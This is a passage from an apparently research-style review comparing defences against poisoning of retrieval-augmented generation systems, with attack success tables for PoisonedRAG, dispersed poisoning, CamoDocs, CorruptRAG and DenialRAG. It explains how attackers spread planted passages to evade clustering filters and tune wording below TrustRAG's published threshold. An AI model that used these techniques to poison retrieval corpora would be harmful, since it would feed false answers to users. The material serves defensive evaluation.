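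The median in the talk by Kim and colleagues removes this limit, so the filter could count all 12 planted passages, which would fit the low ASR much better. The paper doesn't specify which version produced the results, and the PyPI description only refers back to the paper. A filter rebuilt from the printed formula will probably give worse results on HotpotQA than the published ones.

### Where RAGDefender did badly

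Kim and colleagues also added RAGDefender to three more elaborate retrieval systems. BlendedRAG combines embedding search with keyword search, REPLUG adds retrieved text to a model without changing the model, and SELF-RAG trains a model to decide when to retrieve. All three tests used LLaMA-2 7B, Contriever and a 6× poison ratio. These are the attack success rates before and after filtering, beside the filtered rate for an ordinary system with the same model, retriever and ratio:

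| Dataset | Ordinary system, filtered | BlendedRAG | REPLUG | SELF-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 5% | 89% → 62% | 76% → 11% | 73% → 5% |
| HotpotQA | 10% | 94% → 45% | 81% → 32% | 62% → 24% |
| MS-MARCO | 12% | 87% → 78% | 66% → 14% | 57% → 10% |

With BlendedRAG, the attack still succeeded on 62% of questions on average, and on MS-MARCO the filter made little difference. Kim and colleagues describe the filter as effective in all three systems and don't discuss this result. The filter may have done worse here because keyword search brings in benign passages that share more words with the question and with each other, which would make the planted group stand out less. Changing how the system searches undid most of the filter's benefit, although switching among three embedding retrievers had made almost no difference.

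Very large attacks also succeed. At a ratio of 100× on HotpotQA, or 200 planted passages against two golden ones, ASR with LLaMA-2 7B rose to 82%. Kim and colleagues reply that even a human reader could hardly find the correct answer in such a set, and that ordinary monitoring should detect so many new passages. Both points seem fair. Kim and colleagues give the starting ASR at 1× as 8%, but their table lists 16% to 19% at 1× and 8% at 2×. They also say that ASR rises steadily with the poison ratio, but their results from 1× to 6× contradict this.

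At the other extreme, they planted a single passage for each HotpotQA question and measured an ASR of 20% with Vicuna 7B. They don't give the rate without a filter, so we can't tell how much RAGDefender lowered it.

Kim and colleagues warn that performance can be inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages, and say that three to five is usually best. The paper doesn't make clear whether the ten includes planted passages or counts only the passages before poisoning. If it includes planted passages, the warning covers every Natural Questions test from 2× upwards, including the 4× result that Kim and colleagues highlight. Otherwise, it doesn't affect those tests.

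The missed Berne passage, which closely resembles the golden one, shows a weakness that doesn't depend on the size of the set. Cases like this made up the 3% of planted passages that the filter missed, although the attacker wasn't trying to imitate the golden passage. An attacker who tried could presumably produce many more.

### Attackers who knew about the filter

Kim and colleagues then tested attackers who knew how RAGDefender works and rewrote their passages to avoid it. They used MS-MARCO at a 2× ratio, where the attack succeeded 97% of the time without a filter. The attack success rates were:

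| What the attacker changed | RAGDefender | RobustRAG | Discern-and-Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made planted passages less similar | 15% | – | – |
| Manipulated relations in embedding space | 5% | 76% | 42% |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 12% | 73% | 41% |
| Paraphrased with new sentence structures | 8% | 79% | 38% |
| Combined these strategies | 13% | 80% | 45% |

(The slides by Kim and colleagues put RobustRAG's 76% beside the 15% result, so the first two rows may describe overlapping tests.)

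Against ordinary PoisonedRAG passages at the same ratio, RAGDefender's ASR was between 4% and 10%, depending on the answering model. Knowing about the filter therefore helped the attacker only a little. Kim and colleagues suggest that planted passages have to keep certain key terms to stay relevant, so synonyms can't hide them from the keyword count. This can't fully explain the result, because Stage 2 still has to find the passages by their similarity.

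It's also unclear how hard these attackers tried. The paper doesn't report how similar the planted passages were after rewriting, so the attempt to make them less similar may have failed. Nor does it state whether the attackers could run the filter on their drafts and keep the versions that got through, which anyone who installs the public package can do. An attacker who optimised against the filter should do at least as well with more options, but combining the strategies gave 13%, less than the 15% from reducing similarity alone.

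All of these attackers still planted twice as many poisoned passages as there were benign ones. None planted fewer, although an attacker who knows the filter looks for groups would have an obvious reason to.

In another test, the attacker planted several groups of passages for each question, with each group supporting a different wrong answer. At a 10× ratio on Natural Questions, RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate from 99% to 18%. Kim and colleagues also tried planted passages meant to make the model refuse to answer or give a biased opinion, which succeeded 3% and 5% of the time on HotpotQA at 2×. They acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open problem.

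### TrustRAG: clustering helps from the second planted passage

Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG by planting one to five poisoned passages in the corpus for each question and retrieving five passages. Their counts include any planted passages the retriever missed, so fewer may have reached the filter. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B. Astute RAG, another defence, also has the model compare passages with its own knowledge but doesn't cluster them.

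| Planted passages | No defence | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% | 11% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% | 19% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% | 24% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% | 29% |

When there were two or more planted passages, clustering provided most of TrustRAG's protection, and TrustRAG did much better than Astute RAG. With only one, clustering alone let half of the attacks succeed, and the two defences performed about equally. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, Astute RAG did slightly better, with 16% of attacks succeeding compared with 18% for TrustRAG.

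Zhou and colleagues measure detection with F1, a score that is high only if a filter catches most planted passages and removes few benign ones. On Natural Questions, the clustering stage scored between 78% and 98%, depending on the encoder, when there were two or more planted passages, but at most 6% when there was only one. They present this as intentional, since they rely on the second stage to catch a lone planted passage.

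TrustRAG's accuracy on the same questions stayed between 82% and 85% whether the attacker planted no passages or five. With five planted, the retrieved set may contain no genuine passages, so most of the correct answers must come from the model's memory. Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of the questions correctly with no retrieved passages. The gap is larger on HotpotQA, where 38% of answers were correct from memory and 67% were correct using TrustRAG with five planted passages. Part of this gap might arise because some HotpotQA questions have only two possible answers, so rejecting the planted one leaves the right one.

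Zhou and colleagues also planted passages that differed in meaning, reasoning and style. With Mistral Nemo on Natural Questions, the attack success rate stayed at 9% or lower. This is a relevant test of dispersed poisoning, but the figure covers both stages together, so the second stage could have rejected false answers about well-known facts even if the clustering failed.

### GRADA: one planted passage among ten

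Zheng and colleagues planted only one passage per question. They considered planting five impractical for an evaluation, because every retrieved passage was then poisoned and the attack always worked. They tested each combination of attack and defence on 100 questions from each of three datasets, with three random seeds.

Against PoisonedRAG, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the answering model, ASR was:

| Version of GRADA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
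|---|---|---|
| No defence | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| Word overlap (BM25) | 13.5% | 16.5% |
| Word overlap with question penalty | 3% | 8.5% |

The embedding version is the weakest, perhaps because a false passage on the right subject has an embedding close to those of the clean passages. On Natural Questions, the same version cut the attack success rate from 98% to 2% against a different attack, which inserts instructions for the model into a passage. Those passages are presumably much less like ordinary text on the subject.

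The question penalty produces the best result, but an attacker could perhaps avoid it easily on HotpotQA. In the PoisonedRAG experiments on that dataset, false text filled nearly the whole retrieved set even when the attacker made no special effort to make it resemble the question. Against ordinary PoisonedRAG passages on HotpotQA, the two versions without the penalty reduced ASR by only about 10 points, while the version with it reduced ASR by more than 30. Zheng and colleagues think the multi-hop questions are the reason.

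Two ordinary rerankers, which reorder passages by relevance to the question, left the attack success rate (ASR) almost unchanged. A planted passage is designed to be relevant, so the method's reduction in ASR comes from comparing it with other passages.

### The tests side by side

The four filters' developers each chose a different poison share:

| Filter | Test | Planted share | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
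|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGDefender | Natural Questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 of 25 | 89% | 2% to 4% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 4 for 5 places | 98% | 1% |
| TrustRAG, both stages | Natural Questions, Llama 3.1 8B | 1 for 5 places | 73% | 9% |
| GRADA, with question penalty | Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 of 10 | 56% | 3% |
| ReliabilityRAG | Simulated contradiction graphs | Up to about 3 of 10 | – | Planted passage almost never kept |

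(RAGDefender's result is a range because Kim and colleagues give 2% in their abstract and 3% to 4% in an appendix. The ReliabilityRAG row comes from the simulations described earlier, which involved no answering model and so have no ASR.)

Each filter did well, but the table doesn't show which is best. At least 50% of the passages were planted in RAGDefender's main tests, compared with 10% in GRADA's, so the two were never tested under similar conditions. Both sets of tests suit the assumptions of the filter being tested, as do the ReliabilityRAG simulations, which assumed that errors were independent.

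The developers' choice of benign passages matters as much as the number of planted ones. In their RAGDefender tests on MS-MARCO, Kim and colleagues found an average similarity of .976 between planted passages and .309 between benign ones. The benign average in the GRADA paper is .82. The two teams used different encoders, which could explain part of the difference, but Kim and colleagues also combined one golden passage with others only loosely related to the question. Those are bound to be less alike than the passages a good retriever ranks highest.

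A group of similar passages looks suspicious when the similarity between benign passages is .309, but when it is .82, a passage unlike the others looks suspicious. Each team's measurement supports its own filter, so an operator would need to measure the similarity between benign passages in their own corpus before relying on either filter.

Developers' experiments are good evidence that a filter can work when its assumptions hold, and their ablations help to identify which parts make it effective. The experiments are weaker evidence that the filter beats other defences, because those defences may have been tested under conditions they weren't designed for, as RobustRAG was at 4×. The evidence is weakest for adaptive attacks, where a low ASR may only mean that the developers' attacker wasn't very good.

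## Tests by others when several poisoned passages are retrieved

When they tested RAGDefender, Kim and colleagues put a golden passage into every retrieved set, so the filter always had something useful to keep. If an attacker plants as many passages as the retriever returns, the set may contain nothing useful. *Divide and Doubt*, from September 2026, tested RAGDefender and seven other defences under roughly those conditions. On HotpotQA, RAGDefender barely changed the attack success rate (ASR).

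### Five planted passages for five places

The researchers took 100 questions from each of HotpotQA and Natural Questions and used three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. For each question, they planted five passages in the full Wikipedia corpus and retrieved five. They ran every defence with its official settings, so RAGDefender used multi-hop mode on HotpotQA and single-hop mode on Natural Questions.

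An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the attacker's answer and left out the correct one. Kim and colleagues, who developed RAGDefender, also counted responses that contained both answers, so the stricter rule should have made RAGDefender look better than in their tests, not worse.

The comparison included InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to trust, and RAGuard, which drops passages that have suspicious perplexity or lie unusually close to the question. These are the success rates of ordinary black-box PoisonedRAG passages with Llama, Qwen and Mistral, in that order:

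| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90%, 91%, 89% | 86%, 92%, 91% |
| RAGDefender | 93%, 96%, 87% | 75%, 86%, 85% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 91%, 96%, 91% | 88%, 92%, 95% |
| RobustRAG | 59%, 74%, 72% | 38%, 63%, 48% |
| InstructRAG | 77%, 76%, 84% | 68%, 71%, 88% |
| Astute RAG | 38%, 56%, 50% | 20%, 41%, 36% |
| RAGuard | 5%, 8%, 4% | 53%, 62%, 60% |
| SeCon-RAG | 3%, 2%, 2% | 3%, 4%, 4% |
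| TrustRAG | 3%, 2%, 2% | 3%, 4%, 5% |

On HotpotQA, RAGDefender's average ASR was 92%, compared with 90% without a defence. With 100 questions, a gap that small is probably noise. On Natural Questions, RAGDefender lowered the average from 90% to 82%, a real but small improvement. ReliabilityRAG didn't help on either dataset.

### Why these filters fail on an all-planted set

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran the same PoisonedRAG attack with the same retriever, Contriever, and found that planted passages filled the retrieved set on HotpotQA and nearly filled it on Natural Questions. Most filters in the *Divide and Doubt* comparison therefore probably had few or no benign passages to choose from.

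The limits on N_adv mean that RAGDefender must keep at least one of five passages in single-hop mode and at least three under the multi-hop formula as printed. If all five are planted, every passage it keeps is planted too, and its ranking is useless because it can only compare planted passages with each other.

Even one remaining poisoned passage can be enough to make the model repeat the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted five passages per question and then reran the successful attacks with one planted passage at a time. On HotpotQA, Llama 3 8B repeated the attacker's answer in 96 of 100 cases, and in all 96, at least one of the planted passages could produce that answer without the other four. On Natural Questions, this was true of 91 of the 92 successful attacks. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a single passage was enough in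 all 95 successful attacks.

ReliabilityRAG instead fails because all five passages lead the model to the same false answer. There are no contradictions between them, so the largest consistent set is the whole retrieved set, and the filter passes every planted passage to the model. RobustRAG also needs most of the retrieved passages to be genuine, but it did somewhat better.

The same problem affects detectors that only raise an alarm. Dahal and Xiong tested two, one based on the spread of the retrieval scores and the other on a gap between them. They set both to flag about 1% of clean retrieved sets. On HotpotQA, each caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage, but none of the 96 with five. A single planted passage scores noticeably higher than its neighbours, whereas five have similar scores and leave no gap.

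They also tried three detectors that treat the retrieved set as a graph and measure how well connected it is or how easily it splits into groups. With Mistral 7B and five planted passages, none caught more than one successful attack on either dataset. This makes sense, since a detector that looks for two groups needs some benign passages to form the second group.

### How TrustRAG avoids the problem

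TrustRAG can do well here because it doesn't need a benign passage. Its clustering step may remove both groups if both are tight enough. The model can also reject any remaining passages by comparing them with its own answer from memory.

Memory alone explains only part of the result. Astute RAG, which uses the model's memory without clustering, had an average ASR of 48% on HotpotQA and 32% on Natural Questions. RAGuard uses neither memory nor clustering, and its ASR on HotpotQA was 6%. It judges passages individually, so a set full of planted passages is no harder for it than a set with one. However, its ASR on Natural Questions was 58%, so this kind of check doesn't work reliably across datasets.

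A low ASR doesn't guarantee correct answers, and *Divide and Doubt* reports no accuracy figures. Zhang and colleagues report both measures in the RAG Security Bench, which covers 13 attacks and seven defences. With GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, the black-box PoisonedRAG attack had an ASR of 62% without a defence, and accuracy was 27%. TrustRAG lowered the ASR to 5% and raised accuracy to 68%. Its ASR was at most 6% against any of the 13 attacks on that dataset, including attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer. RobustRAG had the next lowest ASR against PoisonedRAG, at 31%, and the other five defences were between 57% and 62%.

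TrustRAG's result also depends on how researchers score the responses. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG on HotpotQA with five planted passages. It reduced the responses that mentioned the attacker's answer from 96 to 32 out of 100. They then had a language model judge whether each response endorsed that answer. Among the responses it could clearly classify, only about 10% did. A model that writes "some passages say Lyon, but the capital is Paris" mentions the false answer without endorsing it, and TrustRAG's prompts encourage this kind of comparison. The strict rule in *Divide and Doubt* doesn't count such a response as a success, which could be one reason its figures for TrustRAG are so low.

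Both datasets also suit TrustRAG, because the model can often answer from memory when the filter removes useful evidence. It couldn't do this for questions about recent events.

### Who chose the conditions

*Divide and Doubt* mainly presents a new attack, and RAGDefender and ReliabilityRAG failed against ordinary PoisonedRAG, the baseline that attack was meant to beat. The researchers had little reason to make that baseline stronger than it is, although a new attack looks more impressive if existing defences fail. Five planted passages for five places is also the default in the original PoisonedRAG experiments.

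The setting is still extreme because it leaves out almost all benign passages, while Kim and colleagues guaranteed at least one. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* tested RAGDefender's released code on five clean and five planted passages, and the filter removed 88% of the planted ones. The two outside tests are consistent with each other if the filter's success depends on having enough benign passages in the set.

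In another experiment, the researchers replaced Contriever with a different retriever, DPR, which returned only 43% of the passages planted by their own attack, or about two of the five per question. RAGDefender and ReliabilityRAG would each have had several benign passages to work with, but the experiment didn't include either filter.

RAGDefender did work against one attack in the main comparison, prompt injection, in which the planted passages contain instructions for the model instead of false evidence. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 41% to 59% of HotpotQA questions and 40% to 65% of Natural Questions queries. RAGDefender reduced its success rate to 0% to 3% on HotpotQA and 0% to 4% on Natural Questions. With ReliabilityRAG, the attack still succeeded on 38% or 39% of HotpotQA questions.

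It isn't clear why RAGDefender did so well here. If all five retrieved passages contained the instruction, the filter would have had to keep at least one, and the ASR would probably be higher than 3%. The retriever may have returned fewer of these passages, leaving some benign ones in the set. In the RAG Security Bench, prompt-injection passages filled the retrieved set on HotpotQA, but that benchmark ranked passages by cosine similarity, whereas *Divide and Doubt* used the dot product. Or the released code may remove more passages than the printed formula allows.

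### Planted passages that don't resemble each other

Planted passages from ordinary attacks tend to form a group. *GuardRAG* examined 900 retrieved sets from three attacks on three datasets. In 896 sets, the planted passages were closer to each other than to the benign ones, and in 862, a clustering algorithm put every planted passage into a single group. This supports the idea behind RAGDefender and TrustRAG, at least when attackers don't try to hide how similar their passages are.

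Dispersed poisoning removes that resemblance. The planted passages support the same false answer but differ in wording, style and embedding. In *Divide and Doubt*, the average similarity within a planted set on HotpotQA fell from .90 for ordinary PoisonedRAG passages to .71 for dispersed ones. On Natural Questions it fell from .85 to .63. The table shows how the average ASR across the three models changed:

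| Defence | HotpotQA, ordinary → dispersed | Natural Questions, ordinary → dispersed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% → 91% | 90% → 88% |
| TrustRAG | 2% → 29% | 4% → 18% |
| SeCon-RAG | 2% → 26% | 4% → 19% |
| RAGuard | 6% → 64% | 58% → 81% |
| Astute RAG | 48% → 63% | 32% → 38% |
| RAGDefender | 92% → 91% | 82% → 83% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% → 92% | 92% → 91% |

Dispersal didn't make the attack stronger when there was no defence, so the increases come from evading the defences. TrustRAG still stopped most attacks. The rows for RAGDefender and ReliabilityRAG are weak evidence about dispersal, because both filters were already failing against the ordinary attack. A fair test of dispersal against RAGDefender would need retrieved sets with enough benign passages for the filter to stop the ordinary attack.

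The fall in similarity can't fully explain TrustRAG's higher ASR. When the researchers tuned ordinary PoisonedRAG passages to the retriever, the average similarity on HotpotQA was .70, slightly lower than for the dispersed black-box passages, yet TrustRAG kept the ASR of those attacks to 2%. The researchers measured similarity with Contriever, and another encoder could give different similarities for the same passages. TrustRAG also checks for shared wording, which embeddings measure only indirectly.

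An ablation suggests that wording is an important factor. The researchers' normal method limits how much wording any two planted passages can share. With these limits, 90.5% of the retrieved planted passages survived the filter that TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG use before the model reads anything, compared with 42.9% without them. The average ASR against the two defences was 43.6% with the limits and 26.5% without them. With no defence, ASR stayed above 90% in both cases.

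These figures come from Qwen2.5 alone, on both datasets. In the main tables, results for the same model, defences and settings average 33%, about ten points below the 43.6% in the ablation. The researchers rebuilt the planted passages for the ablation, so some of that difference may be ordinary variation between batches. This makes the 17-point effect of the wording limits on ASR less certain, though the difference in survival is much larger.

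The attack got no feedback from any defence, and the researchers say they set the wording limits without looking at the results. But their limit for the most similar pair matches TrustRAG's published wording threshold, so the attack happens to be well suited to evading TrustRAG. A fixed public threshold offers little protection against an attacker who has read it.

One passage in each dispersed set questions the evidence for the correct answer instead of only supporting the false one. Including this passage raised ASR by about seven points on average across the defences. This is a problem for methods that ask the model to settle disagreements, because the planted text includes an argument about how to settle them.

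### CamoDocs and two commercial models

Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CamoDocs*, tested another dispersed attack on a larger scale, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. They planted ten passages per question and retrieved five. The seven defences they tested did not include RAGDefender, GRADA or ReliabilityRAG, so the results are only indirect evidence about those filters.

The defences include a simple query detector, which removes passages that nearly repeat the user's question. An isolation forest removes the passages whose embeddings are easiest to separate from the others. The remaining defences are a language model that screens each passage, a reranker, a majority vote over answers from single passages, RobustRAG and TrustRAG. The table compares ordinary PoisonedRAG passages with CamoDocs on HotpotQA:

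| Defence | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query detector | 8% → 75% | 9% → 76% | 2% → 72% |
| Majority vote | 55% → 59% | 60% → 69% | 57% → 64% |
| RobustRAG | 53% → 53% | 52% → 61% | 47% → 56% |
| Isolation forest | 62% → 76% | 62% → 76% | 61% → 72% |
| Language-model screen | 60% → 71% | 63% → 70% | 65% → 68% |
| Reranker | 62% → 62% | 61% → 57% | 63% → 45% |
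| TrustRAG | 8% → 29% | 6% → 24% | 4% → 8% |

Surprisingly, the query detector was about as good as TrustRAG against ordinary PoisonedRAG, even though it doesn't compare passages with each other. It fails completely against CamoDocs, because CamoDocs passages don't repeat the question. The average ASR across the seven defences was 62% with GPT-5.4-mini and 55% with Claude Haiku 4.5, so the attack still works on newer commercial models. Both models are small, though, and the results may not apply to larger ones.

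TrustRAG was again the strongest defence, but a fairly small difference in the passages' similarity was associated with a large difference in how often the attack succeeded against it. CamoDocs passages had an average similarity of about .84, measured with the encoder that TrustRAG uses for clustering, and the attack succeeded 29% of the time. In a control version whose word changes weren't chosen to spread the passages out, the average was about .90 and the attack succeeded 16% of the time. TrustRAG's default threshold in these tests was .88, between the two averages.

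When Jung and colleagues replaced TrustRAG's K-means clustering with DBSCAN, ASR rose to between 37% and 39%, because DBSCAN treated nearly all the passages as isolated points and found no group to remove. Kim and colleagues also got their worst results with DBSCAN.

Jung and colleagues planted ten passages per question using CorruptRAG, an attack that normally plants one. The attack's success rate against TrustRAG fell from 30% to 8% because the passages now formed a cluster. Planting more passages therefore helps an attacker only if they differ enough from one another.

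### How far planted passages can spread

An attacker can't make the passages arbitrarily different, because each one still has to be close enough to the question for the retriever to find it. Jung and colleagues express this as an equation. Let x₁ to x_β be the embeddings of β planted passages, c their average, and q the embedding of the question. Then

mean of ‖xⱼ − q‖² = mean of ‖xⱼ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖²

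The left side measures how far the passages are from the question, and the first term on the right measures how far they are from their own average. The last term can't be negative, so the passages, taken together, can't be farther from their average than from the question.

Suppose five planted passages have unit-length embeddings, each with a cosine similarity of .80 to the question. The squared distance from each passage to the question is 2 − 2 × .80 = .40, so their spread (the mean squared distance from their average) is at most .40. The average pairwise similarity of five unit-length embeddings is 1 minus 5/4 of the spread, so here it is at least .50.

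This is a weak guarantee for a defender. Benign passages at the same distance from the question satisfy the same equation, so planted passages need not be more alike than benign ones. The equation also applies only to the retriever's encoder. RAGDefender compares passages with a separate encoder, where the attacker doesn't need to keep them close to the question.

The trade-off seems to weaken CamoDocs somewhat in practice. On Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, its average ASR across the seven defences was 32%, compared with 42% for ordinary PoisonedRAG. A CamoDocs variant that also repeated the question reached 43%. But on HotpotQA, repeating the question cut the attack's success against TrustRAG from 29% to 10%, and the query detector caught nearly all of the poisoned text. Dispersal is most useful to an attacker when false text is easy to retrieve anyway, as it is on HotpotQA.

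### Retrieving more passages

Retrieving more passages than the attacker is likely to plant, an obvious response to the failure on sets where every passage is planted, does little without a filter. Zou and colleagues had already found that the attack often succeeded with fifty passages retrieved. In the RAG Security Bench, Zhang and colleagues retrieved between 5 and 30 passages on Natural Questions, and most attacks remained highly effective throughout. Few passages in the corpus contain the correct answer to a given question, so the additional passages retrieved were mostly irrelevant.

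*GuardRAG* shows a larger benefit when a filter uses the extra passages. Its developers retrieve ten passages instead of five, group them by similarity, and give each group C a score:

suspicion = cos(q, μ) × log(|C| + 1) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the average embedding of the group, |C| is the number of passages in it, and σ is their average distance from μ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Large, tight groups close to the question score highest, and the filter removes the top-scoring group if it has at least three passages. Unlike RAGDefender, GuardRAG can keep every passage if it finds no suspicious group, or remove every passage if they all belong to one.

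The developers tested this on HotpotQA with Llama 2 13B and three planted passages per question:

| Passages retrieved | Filter | ASR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 76% | 22% |
| 10 | None | 74% | 26% |
| 5 | GuardRAG | 8% | 60% |
| 10 | GuardRAG | 3% | 86% |

With five passages, the filter alone accounts for most of the drop in ASR and raises accuracy from 22% to 60%. Retrieving ten adds another 26 points of accuracy, probably because the model has more benign passages to draw on after the filter removes the planted ones.

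The same approach may not work for ReliabilityRAG. GuardRAG's developers also tested it on ten retrieved passages, of which three or five were planted. These are the success rates without a defence and with ReliabilityRAG:

| Dataset | Planted passages | GPT-4o | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 3 of 10 | 32% → 16% | 74% → 18% |
| HotpotQA | 5 of 10 | 30% → 46% | 77% → 48% |
| Natural Questions | 3 of 10 | 22% → 14% | 68% → 14% |
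| Natural Questions | 5 of 10 | 40% → 37% | 80% → 30% |
| MS-MARCO | 3 of 10 | 22% → 20% | 72% → 12% |
| MS-MARCO | 5 of 10 | 23% → 40% | 87% → 42% |

ReliabilityRAG helped when three of the ten passages were planted, but it gave much weaker protection than in the simulations by Shen and colleagues, where protection was nearly perfect. With five planted passages and GPT-4o, it made the system less safe on two of the three datasets. When given all ten passages, GPT-4o was fairly good at ignoring the planted ones. The filter probably removed some of the benign passages that had helped GPT-4o do this, because the five planted passages agreed with each other and many of the benign ones gave no answer.

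Retrieving more passages therefore helps a majority rule only if the additional passages answer the question. A similarity filter can also benefit from irrelevant passages, because they make the planted group stand out. RAGDefender might benefit in the same way, but Kim and colleagues warn that its performance becomes inconsistent when the system retrieves more than ten passages. GRADA also relies on extra passages, retrieving twice as many as the model will read, but none of the five outside papers that tested attacks on whole RAG systems included it.

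An attacker can respond by planting more passages or making them less alike. GuardRAG's developers tested it against an attacker who could see how the filter responded and choose passages accordingly. The attack succeeded 23% of the time with GuardRAG and 77% without it, and the filter removed only 72% of the planted passages that were retrieved. Since the developers ran these tests themselves, an outside attacker might do better.

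Adding correct text to the corpus appears to help much more than retrieving more passages. Zhang and colleagues expanded each dataset to two larger sizes by adding passages that contained the correct answers. PoisonedRAG's black-box success rate on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% with the medium expansion and 3% with the large one. On HotpotQA it fell from 81% to 20% and then 5%. The correct passages displaced many of the planted ones from the retrieved results and gave the model more evidence for the true answer. Zhang's own earlier attack, a version of CorruptRAG, was the most resilient, still succeeding 20% of the time on the largest Natural Questions corpus.

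If the added passages all give the correct answer in similar words, a filter like RAGDefender may remove them instead of the planted ones.

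## Attacks that plant a single passage

Dispersed poisoning hides a group of planted passages by making them differ from one another. An attacker can also plant just one passage, which removes the similarity between planted passages that RAGDefender and the clustering step in TrustRAG rely on. Newer attacks make that one passage much more persuasive.

### A passage with no partner

Five retrieved passages form ten pairs. If the attacker planted one of the five, four of the pairs include it. If the planted passage is as similar to the benign ones as they are to each other, the most similar pair includes it 40% of the time. When N_adv is 1, RAGDefender has to remove one member of that pair but has no rule for choosing which, so it removes the planted passage about 20% of the time, the same as picking one of the five at random. A larger N_adv improves the odds only because the filter removes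 more passages, both planted and benign.

Filters that look for agreement or contradiction handle a single planted passage better, because benign passages can easily outnumber it if they address the same claim. Suppose the planted passage names Lyon as the capital of France, one golden passage names Paris, and three benign passages describe Versailles. ReliabilityRAG drops the Versailles passages because the model can't answer from them, which leaves one passage for each city. It then keeps the higher-ranked of the two, which may well be the planted one. With a second golden passage, Paris has a majority of two to one and wins regardless of rank, provided the NLI model makes no mistakes. Zhang and colleagues counted fewer than three relevant passages for most Natural Questions queries, so the majority will often be this small.

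### RAGDefender against one planted passage

The 20% ASR that Kim and colleagues reported for one planted passage, with Vicuna 7B on HotpotQA, has no unfiltered rate for comparison. Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026), in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*, provide that comparison for a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They used 1,000 questions per dataset, including TriviaQA, a set of single-hop trivia questions, and made sure that every retrieved set contained the planted passage. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) first and accuracy second:

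| Dataset | Passages retrieved | No defence | RAGDefender |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 5 | 68% / 15% | 70% / 10% |
| HotpotQA | 10 | 66% / 18% | 25% / 19% |
| TriviaQA | 5 | 47% / 54% | 43% / 49% |
| TriviaQA | 10 | 41% / 57% | 22% / 68% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 41% / 33% | 33% / 28% |
| Natural Questions | 10 | 36% / 35% | 18% / 35% |

With five passages, RAGDefender gave little or no protection and lowered accuracy by five points on every dataset, as the argument about pairs predicts. With ten passages, it cut the attack success rate by about half or more, which the argument doesn't predict.

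Dekel and colleagues don't explain the improvement. RAGDefender may simply have removed more passages. Under the printed multi-hop formula, it can remove at most two of five passages but up to five of ten. Removing half of the passages at random would roughly halve ASR, and ASR fell by about that much on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It fell somewhat more on HotpotQA, so the planted passage may have been unusually central in those sets.

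A lone planted passage doesn't necessarily stand out in embedding space either. Dekel and colleagues called a planted passage distant if it was farther from the average benign embedding than the largest distance between any two benign passages. They found too few distant passages to analyse unless they deliberately planted the farthest of five candidates. This is a problem for filters that look for outliers among embeddings. It also fits the GRADA results, where the embedding-based version gave the weakest protection against a single PoisonedRAG passage.

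### CorruptRAG

An ordinary PoisonedRAG passage only supports the false answer. A CorruptRAG passage also leads the model to treat the correct answer as outdated, so it can succeed even when benign passages outnumber it.

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of their CorruptRAG attack on 100 questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. They planted one passage per question, and the system retrieved five passages. The answering models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo. CorruptRAG succeeded 84% to 98% of the time across all combinations, compared with 52% to 83% for a single black-box PoisonedRAG passage. Retrieving up to 30 passages instead of five made little difference.

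None of the four defences in the paper compares passages with each other. One used a language model to screen each passage for explicit instructions. It caught at most 10% of the planted passages while wrongly flagging about 20% of the benign ones, and the attack success rate stayed at 92% or higher.

In another test, Zhang and colleagues added five passages with the correct answer to the corpus for each question and retrieved ten. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 1% and 17%, but CorruptRAG still succeeded 72% to 81% of the time. If the retriever returned most of the added passages, the model was often giving the answer from one planted passage when several others had the correct one. A filter that counts how many passages support each answer should do well here, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test one.

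### DenialRAG and five defences

In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) present a similar attack, whose passage leads the model to reject the correct answer as a mistake. They compared it with CorruptRAG and three other single-passage attacks on eight answering models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash. They used 100 questions from each of the same three datasets, all of which the system answered correctly without an attack, and retrieved five passages per question.

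Without a defence, DenialRAG's ASR ranged from 31% with GPT-5.5 on MS-MARCO to 94% with Mistral 7B on HotpotQA. CorruptRAG's ranged from 36% to 91%. With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, CorruptRAG's ASR was 44% in these tests, much lower than the 85% its developers reported for the same version of the attack. Both teams used the same retriever and retrieved five passages, so the most likely causes are differences in the questions, the chosen false answers and the scoring. The original figures may not hold for other questions.

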